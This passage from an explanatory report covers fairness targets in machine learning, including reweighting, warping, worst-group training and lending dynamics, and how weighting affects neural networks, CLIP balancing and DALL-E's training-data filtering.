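For the firm, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points. Real models can lose less by changing their least certain decisions. On US census data, a decision tree predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points, because other variables reveal a person's sex. A related method, which duplicates or deletes borderline examples instead of weighting them, cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Kamiran and Calders tested on unaltered records, so the drop in accuracy means that the predictions matched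 people's recorded incomes less often.

### Equality as a fact and as an ideal

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements about such methods to beliefs about things that nobody can observe directly. A college may want to admit students by ability, but it sees only grades and test scores. They describe two "worldviews" about how the two are related:

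- **What you see is what you get.** The scores reflect ability closely enough to compare any two applicants.
- **We're all equal.** Ability has almost the same distribution in every group, so a large difference between groups' scores must come from how the college measures ability.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates the two worldviews for outcomes. Under the first, the recorded outcome is the true one. Under the second, the true outcome is unrelated to group, though the recorded outcome may differ by group, as when police arrest one group more readily for the same crime.

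Both worldviews can be false. For example, 50% of one group and 40% of another might have the ability to succeed while test scores suggest 50% and 20%. Friedler and colleagues allow for this case, and show that a rule that equalizes the groups' results then discriminates against the group with more ability. Such a rule is sure to avoid discrimination, in their sense, only if the groups are equal in ability. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns argues that the important disagreement is over how much structural discrimination has distorted the data, and that rules for individual fairness and rules for group fairness, though often contrasted, can each reflect either view.

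Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can also mean that the groups differ but decision-makers should treat them as if they didn't. The reason might be that the differences come from something outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. They count both readings as the same axiom because the motivation is "ultimately mathematically irrelevant".

It does affect what evidence would change the target. Suppose the firm gives every applicant a two-week trial, with assessors who don't know anyone's sex, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women do well. A developer who had assumed as a fact that men and women were equally suitable should now change the target to 50% for men and 30% for women. One who thinks the gap reflects unequal access to training can keep the equal target, because the trial measured only what people can do today.

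Some targets fall between these two. A college might want to admit the students who would have done best if everyone had gone to equally good schools. Evidence can help identify those students. If some schools admit pupils by lottery, for instance, researchers can compare winners with losers to estimate how much a better school raises scores. But this evidence can't show that the college should admit students on that basis rather than on their current attainment.

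### The fictitious, desired world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) define the ideal precisely in *What Is Fairness?*. Following Aristotle, they hold that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally, and that societies must decide which differences between people count. For example, ethnicity may affect someone's schooling and neighbourhood, and through them the chance of reoffending. Society can take responsibility for those effects rather than leave the individual to bear them. If it does, a court should ask how likely the person would be to reoffend in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where protected attributes such as ethnicity have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other variables.

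Nobody has data from this world, so developers have to construct it. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, propose a method called warping. For mortgage applications, it works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a graph of which variables affect which, including the protected attribute.
2. Take a variable that the attribute affects, such as debt, and find each black applicant's rank among black applicants of the same age.
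3. Replace the applicant's debt with that of the white applicant at the same rank.
4. Do the same for every other variable that the attribute affects, including the outcome.
5. Train, test and use the model on the altered data.

If the median black applicant has debts of 45% of income and the median white applicant of the same age has debts of 35%, the model treats the black applicant's debts as 35%. Warping changes the records rather than their weights, but like reweighting, it has a target distribution.

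The result depends on the graph being right and on the assumption that people would keep their rank within their group. Developers also have to decide whether every effect of the attribute is objectionable. Bothmann and colleagues remove all the effects because they read many current laws as requiring it, but other researchers remove only those they consider unfair.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tried warping and a similar method, fairadapt, on 83,808 home loan applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Of the applicants, 94.8% were white and 5.2% were black. Lenders approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the black ones. Leininger and colleagues trained models to predict whether the lender approved the loan, and tested each model on the same kind of data it was trained on.

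| Gap between black and white applicants, in percentage points | Original data | fairadapt | Warping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted approvals | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Predicted approvals among rejected applicants | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Predicted rejections among approved applicants | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of predicted approvals that were correct | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **AUC (how well the model ranks applicants)** | **0.716** | **0.712** | **0.713** |

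When groups have different base rates, an imperfect model can't close the last three gaps at the same time. The base rates are almost equal in the altered data, so this conflict disappears.

The definition of the desired world doesn't specify what the equal rate should be. Leininger and colleagues note that a developer could also warp white applicants' records to match black applicants', which would remove the effect of race just as well. Warping in one direction gives everyone an approval rate of about 68%, and warping in the other gives about 49%. Kamiran and Calders' weights would keep the overall rate of 66.8%. Race has no effect on approval in any of these worlds, so a developer needs another reason to prefer one.

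### Does fairness then agree with accuracy?

Leininger and colleagues also trained models on the original data with increasingly large penalties for any gap between the groups' average predicted chances of approval. Larger penalties made the models slightly worse at ranking applicants in the original test data but slightly better at ranking them in the altered test data. The researchers conclude that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict once developers measure both in an approximation of the desired world.

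Most of this agreement follows from the choice of test data. In the desired world, outcomes are unrelated to race by definition, so a model that predicts them perfectly also approves the same share of each group. Pushing a model towards equal approval rates therefore tends to bring its predictions closer to the outcomes in the test data. The same would happen with any other ideal, including a bad one. For example, one person could relabel the firm's records to show 20 hires of each sex, and a sexist employer could relabel them to show 40 men and no women. The models in this table rank applicants of the same sex in the same order.

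| Whom the model would hire | Accuracy against the firm's decisions | Accuracy against 20 men and 20 women | Accuracy against 40 men and no women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 men, 10 women | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 men, 20 women | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 40 men, no women | 80% | 60% | 100% |

When accuracy is measured against the sexist employer's ideal, discrimination and accuracy agree perfectly. The table therefore can't justify either hiring only men (the last column) or hiring equally (the third column). Leininger and colleagues warn readers not to prefer the original data just because models score higher on it, since its labels may be biased. That warning is reasonable for someone who already accepts the desired world as the standard, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept that standard. The student example in the previous section is a better test, because the fairer models there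 came closer to exam results that no researcher had altered to make the groups equal.

The experiments show that the methods remove group differences as intended. In 25 simulations where the researchers had built the desired world, the gap in predicted approvals averaged 17.5 points on the original data, 1.3 in the true desired world and 1.8 with either method. Nobody can make this comparison for Wisconsin. A developer can check that the groups' rates are now equal, but not that any particular applicant's adjusted debt is what it would have been in a world without racial effects. The AUC hardly changed in Wisconsin, which is unsurprising because warping alters only black applicants' records, about one in twenty of the total.

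### Protecting the group with the worst errors

A developer can also set a target for the model's errors without specifying what the data should look like. Worst-group training minimizes the highest average loss the model has on any group. The table repeats the lender's three candidate models from the start of the report and adds a fourth.

| Candidate | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Higher of the two |
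| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | **0.16** |

An algorithm can find Model 4 by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. Model 4 has the lowest weighted average loss when group B has between a third and 40% of the total weight. The lender isn't claiming that group B makes up a third of its applicants, and a recount that found 300 applicants from group B instead of 200 wouldn't change its choice. The lender would choose differently if it had evidence that it had measured the losses wrongly, for instance because the 20 borrowers from group B weren't typical of the group.

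This objective depends only on the loss of the worst-served group. Suppose group B's repayments are so erratic that no model can get the group's loss below 0.30. Under worst-group training, a model with losses of 0.31 on group B and 0.10 on group A ranks below one with losses of 0.30 on group B and 0.29 on group A. A developer who considers that a bad trade-off has to combine the worst group's loss with the average loss.

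Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, call such objectives "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, and contrast them with "egalitarian" ones that minimise the gap between groups. Someone who cared only about this gap would prefer a loss of 0.40 on both groups to Model 2. In their lending model, giving more weight to the egalitarian objective can mean accepting fewer people from the better-off group, whereas giving more weight to the Rawlsian one never lowers any group's acceptance rate. A group's loss in this model is either its rate of rejection or its rate of wrongful rejection, which counts only the rejection of people who would have repaid. Choosing between these two measures is also a value judgement.

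### The argument from injustice

The usual case for training towards a desired world can be set out in four steps:

1. The differences between groups in the data come from injustice.
2. A model should not extend injustice.
3. A model trained on the data as it stands would extend the injustice, and one trained as if the differences were absent would not.
4. Therefore developers should train the model as if the differences were absent.

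The first premise combines a causal claim with a moral one. According to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022), earlier work on egalitarian principles holds that whether a distribution of outcomes is fair depends partly on what caused the inequality. Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates with the strong presumption that the differences are "entirely attributable" to historical discrimination and biased data collection. Bothmann and colleagues themselves observe that ethnicity is seldom the only cause of someone's level of education, so society has to negotiate which effects it takes responsibility for. If injustice explains half of a 20-point gap, the argument supports a target gap of 10 points, not zero. Correcting for biased data collection, by contrast, brings the data closer to the actual world.

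Some value targets don't need this premise. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men. Male drivers have more accidents, and nobody had to show that injustice towards men causes this. The case for the ruling is that insurers shouldn't charge people according to their sex, even if sex predicts their claims.

Few people would reject the second premise, but whether the third holds depends on what the decision does. Suppose discrimination has left 20% of group B with diabetes, compared with 10% of an equally large group A, and a clinic uses a model to decide whom to invite for treatment. A model trained as if both groups had a rate of 15% would invite too few people from group B, adding to the injustice. In hiring, by contrast, a low score denies people something they may deserve. Bothmann and colleagues argue that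 only actions towards people can be unfair, so a model can't be unfair by itself. If so, we can't tell whether a desired world is the right target until we know how people will use the predictions.

### Loans that fail in the actual world

The third premise is hardest to defend in lending, because borrowers repay or default in the actual world, whatever world the lender trained its model for. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how a disadvantaged group's average credit score changes after a bank applies a fairness rule. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it.

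Suppose a borrower's score rises by 50 points if they repay a loan and falls by 100 if they default. A loan then raises their expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank gains 1 unit from each loan repaid and loses 4 from each default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. In a group of 100 people, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

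| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| 30% (the bank's most profitable choice) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +11.5 |
| 70% | +3.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 |

A fairness rule that raises lending to a group from 30% to 50% helps that group. At 70%, the group gains less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 90%, its average score falls, which they call active harm. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In their model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline, as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to make the bank a profit than to benefit the borrower. The danger from demographic parity is greatest for a small group, because the bank gives up less profit by raising lending to the small group than by cutting it for the large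 one.

The Wisconsin experiment can't show whether this would happen there. Its labels record which loans lenders approved, not which loans borrowers repaid.

One reply is that banks may underestimate how likely people in the disadvantaged group are to repay. If the 50 people given a 40% chance of repaying really had a 75% chance, lending to 90% of the group would raise its average score by 16.5 points. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules help in more cases when estimates are systematically too low. But this reply assumes that the groups really are equal, or nearly equal, and that the bank's estimates miss this. It supports correcting inaccurate estimates, but it doesn't justify a fairness rule for a lender whose estimates are right.

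Another reply is that loans change the people who receive them. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending and found that demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Whether a fairness rule beat unconstrained lending depended on the task and the starting conditions. Valdrighi and colleagues compared policies by the populations they would produce. Near the break-even point, an extra loan costs the lender almost nothing, and a borrower who repays it becomes a better customer. Suppose accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them cheaper to serve than rejecting them would. Then, under a Rawlsian objective, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could switch to a fairer policy that leaves neither side worse off and one better off. Experiments with US credit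 scores gave the same result when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made.

This supports loosening the lender's standards modestly, but not pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. In the example, it favours lending to some people whose chance of repaying is just below 80% and whose scores would still rise on average. The argument also assumes that a higher score after one repaid loan means a higher chance of repaying the next. Valdrighi and colleagues warn about measuring a lender's success by the accuracy of its decisions. A borrower who defaults becomes easier to reject correctly, so accuracy can improve because borrowers are worse off.

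Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the benefit directly, by having the bank choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit. With a generous enough limit, the bank in the example would lend to 50% of the group. This is still a value target, since somebody has to decide whose scores matter and how much profit to sacrifice for them. But the policy depends on how likely people are to repay in the actual world, so better evidence about repayment would change it.

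Defenders of fairness rules can point to a limitation in Liu and colleagues' model. It treats rejection as harmless to an applicant's score, although being refused a loan for a course or a car can damage someone's prospects. Liu and colleagues say developers can add such harms to the model, which would make more lending worthwhile.

A lender can also change the loan instead of the prediction. Mitchell and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness assume a fixed set of decisions, and that a lender could offer longer loans at lower interest. If easier terms raised someone's chance of repaying from 60% to 75%, the loan would raise their expected score instead of lowering it. People who want to make up for past injustice could then pay for the lower interest, and the model could keep predicting who will repay.

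## What weighting does to a trained neural network

A developer may choose weights to make the training data match the lender's real applicants or an ideal world. In either case, the weights determine the distribution of the weighted data, but the trained model may follow that distribution closely, partly or hardly at all.

### When weights make no difference

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that if the kind of model being trained can express the true relation between inputs and outcomes, unweighted training is the best choice once there is enough data. Weights matter when the model is too simple to express that relation.

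Suppose again that 90% of the lender's group A and 70% of group B would repay. A model that has to give everyone the same probability predicts 89% without weights and 86% when group A has a weight of 2 and group B a weight of 10. A model that can give each group its own probability predicts 90% and 70% with or without the weights, because they don't change the repayment rate within a group.

This result covers weights that depend only on the inputs, such as an applicant's group. The bank's weight of 99 depends on the outcome (fraud or not), so it changes the probability of fraud that even a perfect model would learn.

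Many neural networks have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit every example, including the chance patterns in a small sample. A network that has memorised the lender's 20 borrowers from group B has almost no loss on them, whatever their weight, but it may predict badly for the other 180 people in the group.

### Why the effect of a weight can fade

Suppose a fraud detector takes a single number as input for each payment. Its training data has one legitimate payment, at 4, and one fraud, at 8. For a payment at x, the detector computes the log-odds of fraud as a × (x − c), where c is the cutoff and the steepness a determines how fast the detector's confidence grows with distance from the cutoff. Any cutoff between 4 and 8 classifies both payments correctly.

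When the detector is confident and right, the log loss is close to e to the power of minus the log-odds in favour of the right answer. If fraud has weight w, the best cutoff for a given steepness balances the two losses:

e^(−a(c − 4)) = w × e^(−a(8 − c))

Solving this gives

c = 6 − ln(w)/(2a)

| Steepness | Best cutoff without weights | Best cutoff with a weight of 99 on fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
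| 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 5.98 |

Once both payments are on the right side of the cutoff, making the model steeper always lowers the loss, so training keeps doing it. The cutoff therefore approaches 6, halfway between the two payments, whatever the weight. This happens slowly because little loss remains. If fraudulent and legitimate payments overlapped, no cutoff would classify them all correctly, the steepness would stop growing, and the weight would continue to affect the cutoff.

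Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this fading. For linear classifiers, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, including those that worst-group training uses. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.)

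They also proved a version for models that predict a number. In a linear model, each training step adds some multiple of each example's inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of the multiples. If there are more parameters than examples, and no example's inputs are a combination of the others', only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every example exactly. All the weighting schemes reach it if training goes on long enough. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a model with 784 parameters. Unweighted training, training with equal total weight for each digit, and worst-group training all arrived at the same parameters.

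Their theorem for neural networks shows that the gap between predictions from training with and without weighting shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. The proof assumes very wide networks of a simple type, trained for a very long time. It gives a reason to expect the effect of weighting to fade in real networks, but doesn't establish by how much.

### Cats, dogs and rare groups

The experiments came before most of the theory. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and 17 weightings, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, it had no clear effect on that number. On an average test picture, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label,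 compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, but changing the weighting evidently mattered little more than changing the random starting point.

The effect of weighting also faded when 5% of the training pictures were given the wrong label, and when BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained to recognise sentences with the same meaning. However, with extreme weights, BERT's results took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually train it on such a task for three or four passes, so they would stop while the weights still had an effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment with pictures of cats and dogs and found the same fading within 500 passes.

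Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied groups that are rare because they break a pattern in the data. They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds has photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, which the network sorts by hair colour. Only 1,387 of 162,770 show blond men.
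- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs does the second sentence contain such a word and still follow from the first.

Unweighted networks trained with standard settings classified at least 99.9% of every group's training examples correctly, but their accuracy on new examples from the worst group was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on the three datasets. Worst-group training raised this accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets, because the training loss was already close to zero for every group.

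The training method made a large difference once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameters. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% for the unweighted network but raised it to 84.6% for the network with worst-group training. When a network has to make some errors, the weights affect which group bears them, as they do when the lender chooses among its candidate models. The next table shows results after tuning the penalty and the length of training for each method.

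| Worst-group accuracy on new examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal total weight for each group | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points on test data with roughly the same pattern as the training data. This is expected because a water background helps to identify waterbirds when most of them are on water. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, that relying on such a pattern can reduce the error on data where the pattern holds. So the unweighted network may be more accurate if the target population is birds in their usual surroundings, while weighting each group equally serves a different target.

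### Keeping the effect of the weights

Penalising large parameters limits the steepness, so some of the effect of the weights remains. Byrd and Lipton found this too, but objected that the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the reason for the weights. In the fraud example, with the weight kept at 99, a penalty that holds the steepness at 2 gives a cutoff of 4.8, and one that holds it at 20 gives 5.9. Zhai and colleagues proved that a penalty too weak to worsen the fit to the training data makes almost no difference. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, switches off random parts of the network during training. It didn't preserve the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

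Stopping training early also helps, but the developer has to decide when to stop. Zhai and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons on real applications, weighting methods did not significantly improve on unweighted training, even with early stopping.

Another option is to change the loss function. Zhai and colleagues describe one that falls as a power of the distance from the cutoff instead of exponentially. If the loss is proportional to one divided by that distance, the steepness cancels out, and the best cutoff satisfies

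(8 − c)/(c − 4) = √w

With a weight of 99, the cutoff stays at about 4.4 however long training continues. But this cutoff depends on the shape of the loss as well as the weight, so it may not be the most accurate one for the population that a weight of 99 represents.

Discarding examples from the larger groups can move the final cutoff, which no positive weight could do. If the bank's data also has a legitimate payment at 2, and the bank deletes the one at 4, the cutoff moves from 6 to 5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data until the groups are equally large can help the worst group when extreme values are fairly common. A larger group is likely to contain more extreme examples, and these can determine where the boundary goes.

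*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging a network beyond the point where it fits all its training data can increase errors on minority groups while reducing the average error. Giving those groups more weight didn't solve the problem, but discarding majority examples did.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on the three datasets above and one of online comments. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset. The last column shows the results without early stopping or strong penalties.

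| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | With weak penalties and no early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Worst-group training | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Discarding examples was the only method in the table that kept performing well without these restraints. Reweighting may have worked partly because it also left examples out. On CelebA, training of Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted network stopped so early that the network had seen only 44% of the majority examples.

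On Waterbirds, balancing the groups by discarding images leaves only 224 of the 4,795, yet it gave the best worst-group accuracy of any method (89.1%). However, the networks had already been trained on a much larger collection of images, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that such tests may be too easy. On MultiNLI, discarding reached only 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for worst-group training. Clémençon and colleagues warn that using fewer images can seriously damage performance on most computer-vision tasks. A developer with few examples of a group has reason to try discarding, but it may not work.

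### Balancing a billion pictures

The effect of weighting is less likely to fade in models that see most of their training examples only once or a few times, because they can't fit each one perfectly. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether balancing works for such models by training more than 150 CLIP models, which match images with captions. They trained most of them on a billion image-caption pairs from the web.

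The algorithm gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping that pair. The target distribution had balanced shares of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. One version also removed correlations between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise a model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. The algorithm discarded about 10% of the data.

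Balancing reduced two kinds of bias. The first, a tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for images that gave no evidence of either, depended mostly on the last data a model saw, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The second, the association between gender and occupation, changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. A short final round of balanced training can therefore remove much of the first bias while leaving most of the second. Decorrelating the related things as well helped with the first bias but left the second worse than balancing gender and occupation alone did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

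The clearest figures on occupations come from a newer type of model, SigLIP, trained on 10 billion examples after filtering out captions that didn't fit their images. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed it pictures of a man and a woman and asked which person had a certain job. The table gives the largest difference for any job between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Collection of test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
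| --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 29.9 points means the model chose one sex about 65% of the time. Balancing removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the difference, even though its target was no association. Someone who looked only at the weights would greatly overestimate the change.

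The weights also had an unintended effect. Balancing gender removed many pictures of people, so a larger share of the training data showed no people. The CLIP models got better on average at classifying objects and worse at matching captions to images, a task whose tests contain many people. With SigLIP and the filtered data, balancing slightly improved both.

### Scarce languages

Developers of multilingual models often sample texts in scarce languages at a higher rate than those languages' share of the data. A common rule raises each language's share to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The shares stay the same at a power of 1 and become equal at a power of 0.

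Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents in language A, 100 million in B and 1 million in C, and the total number it trains on, counting repeats, equals the number it has.

| Power | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Times each document in C appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 91 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3,367 |

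Shimodaira's compromise also raises weights to a power, but there the full correction matches a real population, whereas here it matches an equal split between languages. The 9.0% for language B needn't be its share of speakers, websites or users, and the developer needn't claim that it is. The usual reason for choosing a power of 0.5 is that it gives good test results.

The last column shows a limit to this method. A model that sees the same million documents 91 times may start to memorise them, and beyond some point it learns little more of the language from further repetition. It can memorise its texts in a language with little data while it is still far from memorising its English texts. Weighting languages by their number of speakers can run into the same limit.

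A developer who uses test results to pick the power still has to choose a target. The best power may be closer to 1 if the developer weights test scores by each language's number of users than if every language counts equally.

### Mixing sources of data

Developers of language models must similarly choose how to mix sources such as web pages, books and program code. One approach is to train several small models on different mixes, test them, and use the best mix for the large model. In this invented example, three small models have the following losses, where lower is better.

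| Share of code in training | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average if 10% of the test is code | Average if 50% is code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.970 | 1.850 |
| 20% | 2.01 | 1.40 | **1.949** | 1.705 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.982 | **1.670** |

The best training mix for a population of users can differ from the mix of requests they make, because some skills take more examples to learn than others and training on one source can help with another. For example, if 10% of users' requests are about code, the best training mix for those users might contain 20% code. Training on 10% code to match their requests could then give them a worse model.

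Developers can also adjust the mix automatically during training. Sagawa and colleagues mention work from 2019 that applied worst-group training to language models, with data sources as the groups. They note that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in such models, so the weights affect which losses end up lower. But a method that sets weights by raw loss would keep giving more weight to text that no model can predict well, such as lists of random passwords. Comparing each source's loss with what another model achieves on it can reduce this problem.

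Developers usually choose these weights to get good test performance, without claiming that the weighted data represent a population. If they have a population or ideal in mind, it affects the weights through their choice of tests. A developer who reports only the training mix therefore omits the tests, which would show what the mix is for.

### Checking the outputs

The effect of weights depends on the model, the loss function and the length of training, so a developer can't prove that a model is corrected by showing that the weights were right. The lender's weights of 2 and 10 match its applicants exactly, but a network that memorises all 420 borrowers may predict no better for group B than one trained without weights. The SigLIP results also show that a developer who splits the data equally has not necessarily imposed equality on the outputs.

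A developer who claims that weighting makes a model more accurate can test this by comparing its predictions with outcomes in a fresh sample from the target population, overall and within each group. If the weighting is meant to produce a property the developer values, such as equal approval rates, the test is whether the outputs have that property. Both tests are needed when a developer makes both claims, since a model can pass one and fail the other.

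Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that such checks can matter more than the weights. They normally chose among their trained networks by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of reweighted networks fell by 17.2 percentage points, more than three times the gain from reweighting. The best method that didn't use group labels in training still reached an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2% when group labels were available for the final choice.

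Checking the model's accuracy requires examples it hasn't trained on, and these are hardest to find for the groups that needed extra weight. If the lender tests its model on 20 new borrowers from group B and gets 14 right, the measured accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The lender would need around 80 borrowers to halve that error.

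## Accuracy and diversity in image generators and language models

A lender can eventually check its predictions against which borrowers repaid. If someone asks an image generator for "a firefighter", there is no particular firefighter to compare the picture with, so the developer has to decide what a large number of such pictures should match. OpenAI has aimed at several targets since 2022.

### How a filter removed women

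DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. To see what else the filters changed, the company trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered one. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

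Filtering also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions more than that of "man", by 14% compared with 6%. OpenAI suggested that the collection might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

OpenAI then reweighted the remaining images. It explains the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of what remains is cats, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. Real images don't come sorted into categories, so OpenAI estimated the weights as follows:

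1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered collections.
2. Train a classifier to guess which collection an image came from.
3. For each filtered image, divide the probability that it came from the unfiltered collection by the probability that it came from the filtered one.
4. Use the result as the image's weight in training.

An image with a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered images and a third of the filtered ones. A picture of a dog therefore has a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered collection and a weight of 1.5. A picture of a cat has a 43% chance and a weight of 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

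OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories without learning the filter's exact rule. A classifier that perfectly identified the removed images would give all the remaining ones the same weight, so it couldn't correct for the kinds of images that had become rarer. A cruder classifier gives more weight to the remaining pictures of women because such pictures have become scarcer. This compensates for the removed pictures without bringing back the sexual content.

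After reweighting, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and on the biased examples found earlier, the model's pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's.

This was an accuracy correction whose target population was the original image collection, minus the content OpenAI wanted to remove. It couldn't make the pictures match the world's chief executives, because the unfiltered model already favoured men. OpenAI said that fixing biases in the original collection was a separate and harder problem. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more images in the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

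### Changing the pictures after training

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied "at the system level" when a user asked for a picture of a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it worked.

The word "accurately" suggests an accuracy correction, and the world's population is a natural target for pictures of "a person". It is an odd target for pictures of "a firefighter", though, because firefighters aren't a random sample of humanity. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but this didn't measure whether the images matched any population. Pictures split equally between ten ethnic groups could score well on that measure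 without matching the makeup of the world's population or of firefighters.

OpenAI was more explicit about DALL-E 3. When a user makes a vague request, ChatGPT rewrites it in more detail before passing it to the image generator, and OpenAI tuned these rewrites to describe a wider range of people. It calls this a conscious choice and concedes that the result may not match the demographics of any culture or region, which makes it a value target. OpenAI still scored versions of the system on "accuracy", meaning agreement with its own idealised behaviour. The rewriting also caused more ordinary mistakes, such as adding people to scenes when users hadn't asked for them.

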